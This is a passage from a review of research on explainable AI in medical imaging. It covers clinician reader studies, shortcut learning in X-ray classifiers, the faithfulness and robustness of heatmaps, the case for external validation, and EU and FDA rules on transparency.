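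More reliance is desirable only if the advice is good. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate when participants move towards the model's estimate if it is closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and do not move towards it if it is further away. By this definition, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant difference.

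Reported trust did not rise either. On a scale of 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, though both changes could be due to chance. Participants' confidence in their answers rose from 3.33 to 3.39, a small but statistically significant increase. The explanations appear to have made participants slightly more confident without clearly improving their answers.

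A fall in trust can be the right response. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They saw a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, no better than calling every one normal. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students examined X-rays that showed disease or injury. The participants' trust rightly fell over the course of the study, but a developer who measured success by trust would have counted this as a failure.

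*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review that also covers work outside imaging, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust suitably matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported problems such as over-reliance or automation bias in some circumstances.

### What the 2026 systematic review counted

For *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer evaluators, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk.

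The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome and how many of them reported a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

The six safety studies tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept incorrect predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. The studies are too few and too small to establish how often explanations cause harm, but they give little reason to assume that higher trust makes a diagnosis safer.

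Many studies also relied on clinicians to rate their own understanding, which makes those results less reassuring. In one low-risk study, 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of six kinds of AI output and often overestimated it.

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions overstate the case for explanations, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with unaided clinicians as well as comparisons with AI alone. One of their examples of a positive effect is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans each. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap.

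The AI therefore added 5.2 percentage points and the heatmap only 0.8, or about seven of the 875 readings. The heatmap's gain was not statistically significant, as Ud Din and colleagues note elsewhere in the review. They still count the whole improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as evidence for explanations in their total of 23, and other studies in that total may have the same problem.

The model was right 88.0% of the time, about as often as the neurosurgeons were before they saw the heatmap. To improve much further, they would have needed the heatmaps to reveal the model's mistakes. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of an explanation changed for the worse.

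In another of the low-risk studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed AI explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the added detail than with the simplest AI output, and they found the advice harder to understand. Their trust did not change significantly.

### Explanations in a working hospital

Reader studies are artificial, so clinicians may examine a heatmap more carefully than they would in a busy hospital, or less carefully because no patient depends on the answer. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 deployment in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

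The review doesn't report how many patients or decisions this involved. The result also concerns the prediction and the heatmap together, so it doesn't show whether the physicians looked at the heatmap and disregarded it or ignored the AI entirely. They may have had more convincing evidence from other tests.

Ud Din and colleagues call this the only real-time prospective deployment in the review, but they also list it among four studies in real or nearly real clinical conditions. One of the other three, on grading narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound, reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to rely on explanations or whether they stop reading them.

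### A randomised test of written explanations

More recent systems can explain a diagnosis in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., April 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The advice came from GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

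Spitzer and colleagues compared four groups of physicians. The first worked without advice. The second received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and the third received a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The fourth received a single diagnosis with the steps leading to it, called a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

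However, GPT-4's advice was more accurate when it produced a chain of thought (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). The difference is only one of the 20 cases, but it could account for a large part of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. A regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the chain of thought. A second analysis included only cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were equally correct, or equally incorrect, in every group with advice. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 89.6% with a plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage. They note that this analysis excludes cases where the advice may have mattered most. Even so, the evidence that the explanation itself helped is fairly weak.

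The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. A range gives the results for correct and incorrect explanations.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.2% to 90.1% | 75.0% to 87.7% | 90.8% to 94.0% |
| Incorrect | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed incorrect advice much less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis. Compared with the plain diagnosis, the chain of thought seems to have made them more likely to accept correct advice, but it didn't clearly help them catch errors. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and only four of its 20 chain-of-thought diagnoses were wrong. A radiologist may also have reached GPT-4's wrong answer independently.

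Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of possible diagnoses may have discouraged radiologists from considering anything that was not on it, even though a list might seem to encourage independent thought because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses.

### Do examples and concepts help more than heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations using examples or medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. One reason is that clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region. This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it.

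The strongest study in its favour compared heatmaps with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that would receive a different diagnosis. The 118 participants understood and trusted the counterfactuals more and were more satisfied with them. But they were not medical experts, although the review was supposed to include only evaluations by clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues also report mostly opinions from the study, which don't show whether the participants would have caught an incorrect diagnosis.

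Both positive safety results came from small studies. In one, 16 readers saw similar cases instead of an explanation added after the diagnosis, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten readers saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved both their accuracy and how well their trust matched the AI's reliability. These studies changed how clinicians received advice as well as the kind of explanation. A system could also present heatmaps for and against a diagnosis, so the benefit may come from having to weigh the evidence, whatever its form.

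The review's evidence on concept-based explanations comes partly from three studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly. In a related study, also with ten radiologists, heatmaps did not improve the detection of lesions. In the third, seven radiologists reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not explain the difference. In a larger study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged concept-based explanations of fetal scans useful in about 75% of cases, but this result also reflects the clinicians' opinions.

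There is also evidence against the claim. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, participants were less accurate with prototypes than with boxes when the advice was correct, and prototypes had no clear advantage when it was wrong. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant average benefit from prototypes. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which prototypes and concept scores made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. They discuss this study among the failures of heatmaps, although it is evidence against examples and concepts.

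Heatmaps have not been good at preventing errors either. The review separately describes a mammography experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. An eye-tracking study found that physicians did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe. If clinicians don't examine an explanation more closely when the advice is wrong, replacing a heatmap with a prototype may not help much.

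### Were the explanations faithful?

Few of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful before showing them to clinicians, so a finding of no benefit is often hard to interpret. The clinicians may have failed to use accurate information, or may have been right to ignore a map that had little to do with the model's diagnosis.

The neurosurgeon study is an exception because Jin, Fatehi and their colleagues used a computational test of truthfulness to choose SmoothGrad from 16 common methods. Poor faithfulness is therefore a less likely reason for the small effect, though even the best of the 16 could have been inaccurate for many scans. Wollek and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on their maps, and the gradient-weighted maps, which scored better, barely helped radiologists find more pneumothoraces.

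Nady and colleagues compared their heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of the lesions and reported an average IoU of 0.72, which shows that the maps were plausible. Spitzer and colleagues recorded whether GPT-4's explanations were correct, but an explanation can be medically correct even if the model reached its diagnosis in another way. They acknowledge that such explanations may be unfaithful. People designed the explanations by hand in the mammography experiment and in the experiment with boxes and prototype X-rays, so there was no model reasoning for the explanations to reflect.

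Nicolson and colleagues made their explanations more faithful by simplifying their network until the four displayed prototypes accounted for an average of 80% of its reasoning, up from 42%. But that figure covers only the similarities that produced the estimate, not whether the heatmaps marked the parts of the ultrasound image responsible for those similarities. *Keep the Faith* found that ProtoPNet's heatmaps were at fault in this respect.

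A more informative experiment would give clinicians the same AI diagnoses with either a faithful heatmap or an equally plausible but unfaithful one. If clinicians caught the AI's errors equally often with both, any benefit from the heatmaps would not depend on how accurately they reflect the model. The experiment would also need a group that sees no heatmap, as well as enough incorrect diagnoses to measure automation bias.

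## Finding models that use the wrong evidence, and the case for validation instead

Explanations have a better chance of exposing a shortcut during development than in the clinic, because a developer can look at thousands of them, alter the images and run the network again, while a clinician usually sees one at a time with a patient waiting. Explanations have exposed shortcuts in some well-documented cases, but experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts have had mixed results. Some researchers conclude that hospitals should rely on validation instead, which means measuring how often a model is right on patients who were not in its training data.

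### Side markers in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this approach to see what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). Like the earlier groups, they took the positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from publications and websites, and about 112,000 without it came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the label perfectly.

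The network did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia. Simpler networks lost as much. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

That drop revealed a problem but not its cause, so the researchers drew heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that uses many real X-rays as baselines instead of one black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the image, where shoulder position differed between the sources. The researchers also trained image generators to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive, and the reverse. The generators changed lung density, as a radiologist would expect, but often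 added or removed side markers too.

The generated images show how the two sources differ, but a classifier may not use every difference, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more in the negative image, and none lowered them more in the positive one. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold.

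These edits involved only a few images, but together with the drop in performance at other hospitals they make a strong case. The heatmaps helped by suggesting what to edit. However, the researchers were already suspicious because of where the data came from, and an earlier study had found pneumonia classifiers that used text on the film.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Researchers can test whether explanations also work without such suspicions by planting a shortcut and hiding it from the user. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate a child's bone age), knee X-rays (to detect arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if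 adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as healthy if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

They then measured how similar the heatmaps looked, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
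|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Healthy network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and healthy networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A developer who looked at tagged images would see the tag light up for the faulty network, but it would light up almost as much for the healthy one, so the map could raise a false alarm. A developer who looked only at untagged images would see little evidence of the fault. In the last row, three of the methods gave rather different maps for the two networks. A developer would have no healthy network to compare with, though, and Arun and colleagues found that maps often differ between two trainings of the same network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

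Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them hesitate but not reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only one group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group saw scores for how strongly the model relied on named concepts. The software can only score concepts that somebody has already thought of.

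*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanation methods and concludes that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as detection, since a person might not notice a difference that shows up in a score.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The false alarms have since turned out to be a larger problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and put a translucent watermark on some of the photographs. In one training set, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it was on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal, and a third had no watermarks. The first network had clearly learned to rely on the watermark, because its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common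 on both animals.

Five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark for all three networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area. Whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3% of it. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter. Clark and colleagues think earlier successes need re-examination, including a famous case in which a heatmap marked a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

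The maps may not have been entirely wrong, though. The network trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half of the test images had one (0.87, compared with 0.90), so watermarks affected its output. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. But a developer looking at such a map couldn't tell a learned shortcut from an object that merely interfered with the prediction.

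Comparing explanations over many images has worked better. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Some shortcuts were already in the data, such as rulers beside melanomas and pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts. The researchers planted others, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, and extra brightness in X-rays of enlarged hearts.

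Spectral Relevance Analysis groups images whose heatmaps look alike, and a person then inspects the unusual groups. In melanoma images, it grouped those with the black circle, which always appears in the same place. It did not group the images with rulers, because a ruler can lie anywhere in the photograph. Those images formed a group only when the researchers compared relevance scores from inside the network, which record the kind of feature rather than its position.

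Pahde and colleagues found every shortcut with at least one of their methods, but no single method found them all. They also knew which shortcuts they were looking for. A developer without that knowledge would have to decide whether each unusual group is a shortcut or a rare but legitimate sign of disease, and might stop after trying one method.

### Attention to a cue without reliance on it

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a base-size vision transformer for shortcuts and found one that often concentrated on text in the corner of the film. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. When they replaced the text with realistic-looking tissue, attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 X-rays and hardly changed in the other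 77.

The text therefore attracted the head's attention. But when Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the same head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the X-rays where the head had focused on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. When they disabled two more heads as well, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They infer that the network stores the shortcut in many places, so removing a few heads has no specific effect, and they warn that ordinary testing can't detect it.

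A simpler explanation is that the classifier attends to the text without relying on it. The head already attended to the text in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which can't have learned that a hospital's label predicts disease. Patches can also receive large attention weights when their content barely matters. Painting out the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study reports only how the attention changed.

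### What makes a shortcut easier to find

Already suspecting a problem with the data helps most in spotting wrong evidence in a heatmap. DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative images came from different places, so they had reason to take a highlighted side marker seriously. Someone who saw the same marker highlighted in a map from an unfamiliar dataset might think it was a harmless flaw in the heatmap, which would be a reasonable guess after Clark's results.

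The cue also has to be visible and in one place. Any cardiologist could interpret the maps described in *Mask of Truth*, which showed a network using pacemakers to recognise enlarged hearts. The paper notes that such maps may miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as a particular scanner's noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that networks can also exploit cues that people can't see. In earlier work by the same researchers, classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used traces of sex and race in MRI scans. A map could correctly highlight part of the brain in such a case, but a radiologist would probably mistake it for a sign of disease.

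*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a model may use a shortcut consistently without every heatmap showing it, so developers need to check heatmaps for many images. *RoentMod* (2025) criticises heatmaps because experts have to review large sets of them by hand, which takes time. Grouping the heatmaps by computer reduces this work. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits based on explanations have repeatedly found unexpected faults in accurate models.

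The last step is to test the suspicion without relying on the heatmap. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers. *RoentMod* adds a synthetic disease to a healthy patient's X-ray and records how the model's scores change, including its scores for other diseases. If adding fluid around the lung raises the score for an enlarged heart, the model may be using the fluid as a sign of that condition. The study first removed generated X-rays that looked unrealistic or contained an unintended disease, because either flaw could change the scores by itself.

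### When the explanation changes but the diagnosis does not

An auditor also needs to know how much an explanation depends on details that should not matter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They used four convolutional networks and four based on transformers.

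In one experiment, researchers used software to search for a change to the images that would reduce the importance of the highest-ranked pixels as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The software could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to see.

Repetto and colleagues compared the maps before and after with the same kind of similarity score that Adebayo and colleagues used. On chest X-rays, plain gradients scored 0.29 to 0.38 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.35 to 0.42, depending on the network. Both were among the four most robust methods for convolutional networks. SmoothGrad did best, at 0.64 to 0.93. For transformers, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.53 to 0.92, and a gradient method called LibraGrad scored 0.27 to 0.39.

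Someone who wanted a biased model to pass an audit could use such changes to hide the evidence, but would need to alter the images that the auditor examines. The attack kept only the predicted class fixed, so the predicted probability may have changed, and some of the change in the maps could correctly reflect that.

Ordinary image defects are more relevant to most hospitals, and the same defect can affect one network's maps much more than another's. When Repetto and colleagues lowered the contrast of the skin photographs, a ConvNeXt network was still right 93% of the time, but its Grad-CAM maps had a similarity of only 0.60 to the originals. A ResNet50 network's accuracy fell from 91% to 90%, and its maps had a similarity of 0.92.

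JPEG compression and speckle noise also changed the maps, but these results are weaker evidence about the explanations. Compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 91% to 77%, so the network was responding to the images differently, and a faithful map should change when the network's response does.

SmoothGrad's score on ResNet50 was 0.61 or 0.62 for the skin photographs, however Repetto and colleagues altered them. Because the method uses random noise, two runs on the same photograph may differ by about that much, and comparing repeated runs on unaltered images would show whether they do. Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, since an edge filter that ignores the network would give stable maps too.

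### The argument for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations can help developers audit a model but can't justify a decision about a single patient. A heatmap shows which region influenced the model's output, but not which feature of that region did. If the top of the right lung is highlighted, the clinician has to guess whether the model responded to the rim of air, the sharpness of the image or something else, and will tend to assume it used the feature a doctor would look for. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the result an "illusion of interpretability".

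The explanation may also be wrong for this patient, and the clinician, unlike an auditor, has no way to check it. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend validating models thoroughly, both at the hospital that supplied the data and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

London (2019) argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that accuracy should come before explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing rationale may fail. London believes that careful evidence that a method works can matter more than an account of how it works, and that the same standard should apply to AI.

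### Heatmaps as a warning at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested the claim about single patients on a large scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026). They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested both networks on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

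If clinicians can catch such errors by looking at heatmaps, the maps of wrong findings should look less plausible. Chapagai and colleagues measured this by the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies:

E = (share of the heatmap on the chest) / (share of the image that is chest)

An even spread over the X-ray gives E = 1. The table compares E with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. It lists the AUROC of each for separating correct from false findings.

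| Network | Measure | US training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Heatmap on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional | Confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

For the vision transformer, the heatmap measure stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites. Adding it to a detector based on confidence never helped appreciably with either network, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the training hospital, false findings had slightly more concentrated maps than correct ones with the same confidence. In Hanoi, correct findings had the more concentrated maps, so a rule learned at the training hospital that treated concentrated maps as a sign of error would be wrong there.

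The convolutional network's confidence was a modest guide to which findings were false alarms, but a more useful one than the plausibility of its heatmaps. When the researchers kept the half of the Hanoi findings in which the network was most confident, the share of false alarms fell from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most plausible heatmaps lowered it to 50%.

The measure of plausibility was crude. A map that marked a chest drain would have scored well because the drain lies on the chest, though a radiologist might have rejected the map at once. The study shows that one automatic check fails, but no radiologists took part, so it does not show that every human check would fail. Still, its result is consistent with the randomised trial of deliberately biased models, in which heatmaps did not clearly help clinicians avoid the models' errors.

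### Replies to the case for validation

The best reply to the case for validation comes from the COVID-19 study. A model can pass a test at another hospital and still use a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a model that relies partly on sex will do well at both. They concluded that external validation alone may be insufficient and that developers should examine explanations before a model goes into use.

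A defender of validation can answer that the test was badly chosen, because patients with a small pneumothorax and no drain would expose a model that relies on drains, as they did for the encoders of Li and colleagues. But someone has to suspect the drain before choosing those patients, and heatmaps are one way to get the idea. In an audit, explanations can therefore suggest possible faults, and validation can test for them. This does not support using a heatmap to justify one patient's diagnosis.

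The comparison with aspirin also has limits. Randomised trials established what aspirin does for patients, whereas most tests of imaging models measure only how often the model agrees with existing labels. And unlike a drug's chemistry, the evidence that a classifier uses may change from one hospital to the next. At Stanford, the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the threshold from the training hospital, it detected less than 1% of them, compared with 42% before. London could accept all this, since his argument depends on careful testing, but it means that one successful validation can't replace a test at each hospital.

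Developers have so far put more effort into explanations than into such tests. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of AI for medical images. Most included an explanation method such as Grad-CAM, but tests on outside data were limited and inconsistent, and many of the high accuracies came from internal tests. The review is small and selected studies with at least one "responsible AI" component, so it can't show how common the problem is across the field.

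### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that requires assessment by an outside body. That covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. The article does not require heatmaps or any other kind of explanation. Article 14 also requires that people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of automation bias.

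Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but only for the uses listed in an annex, such as emergency triage. The right does not cover imaging software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The original text of the EU AI Act applies the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, to 2 August 2028, so developers need to check which date is in force.

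The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats explanation as one part of transparency. In principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, it asked developers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it also recommended describing the model, its data and its performance to users. Neither document is binding, and neither contains a general requirement for heatmaps.

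US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a developer can't avoid FDA oversight of an X-ray classifier by adding an explanation.
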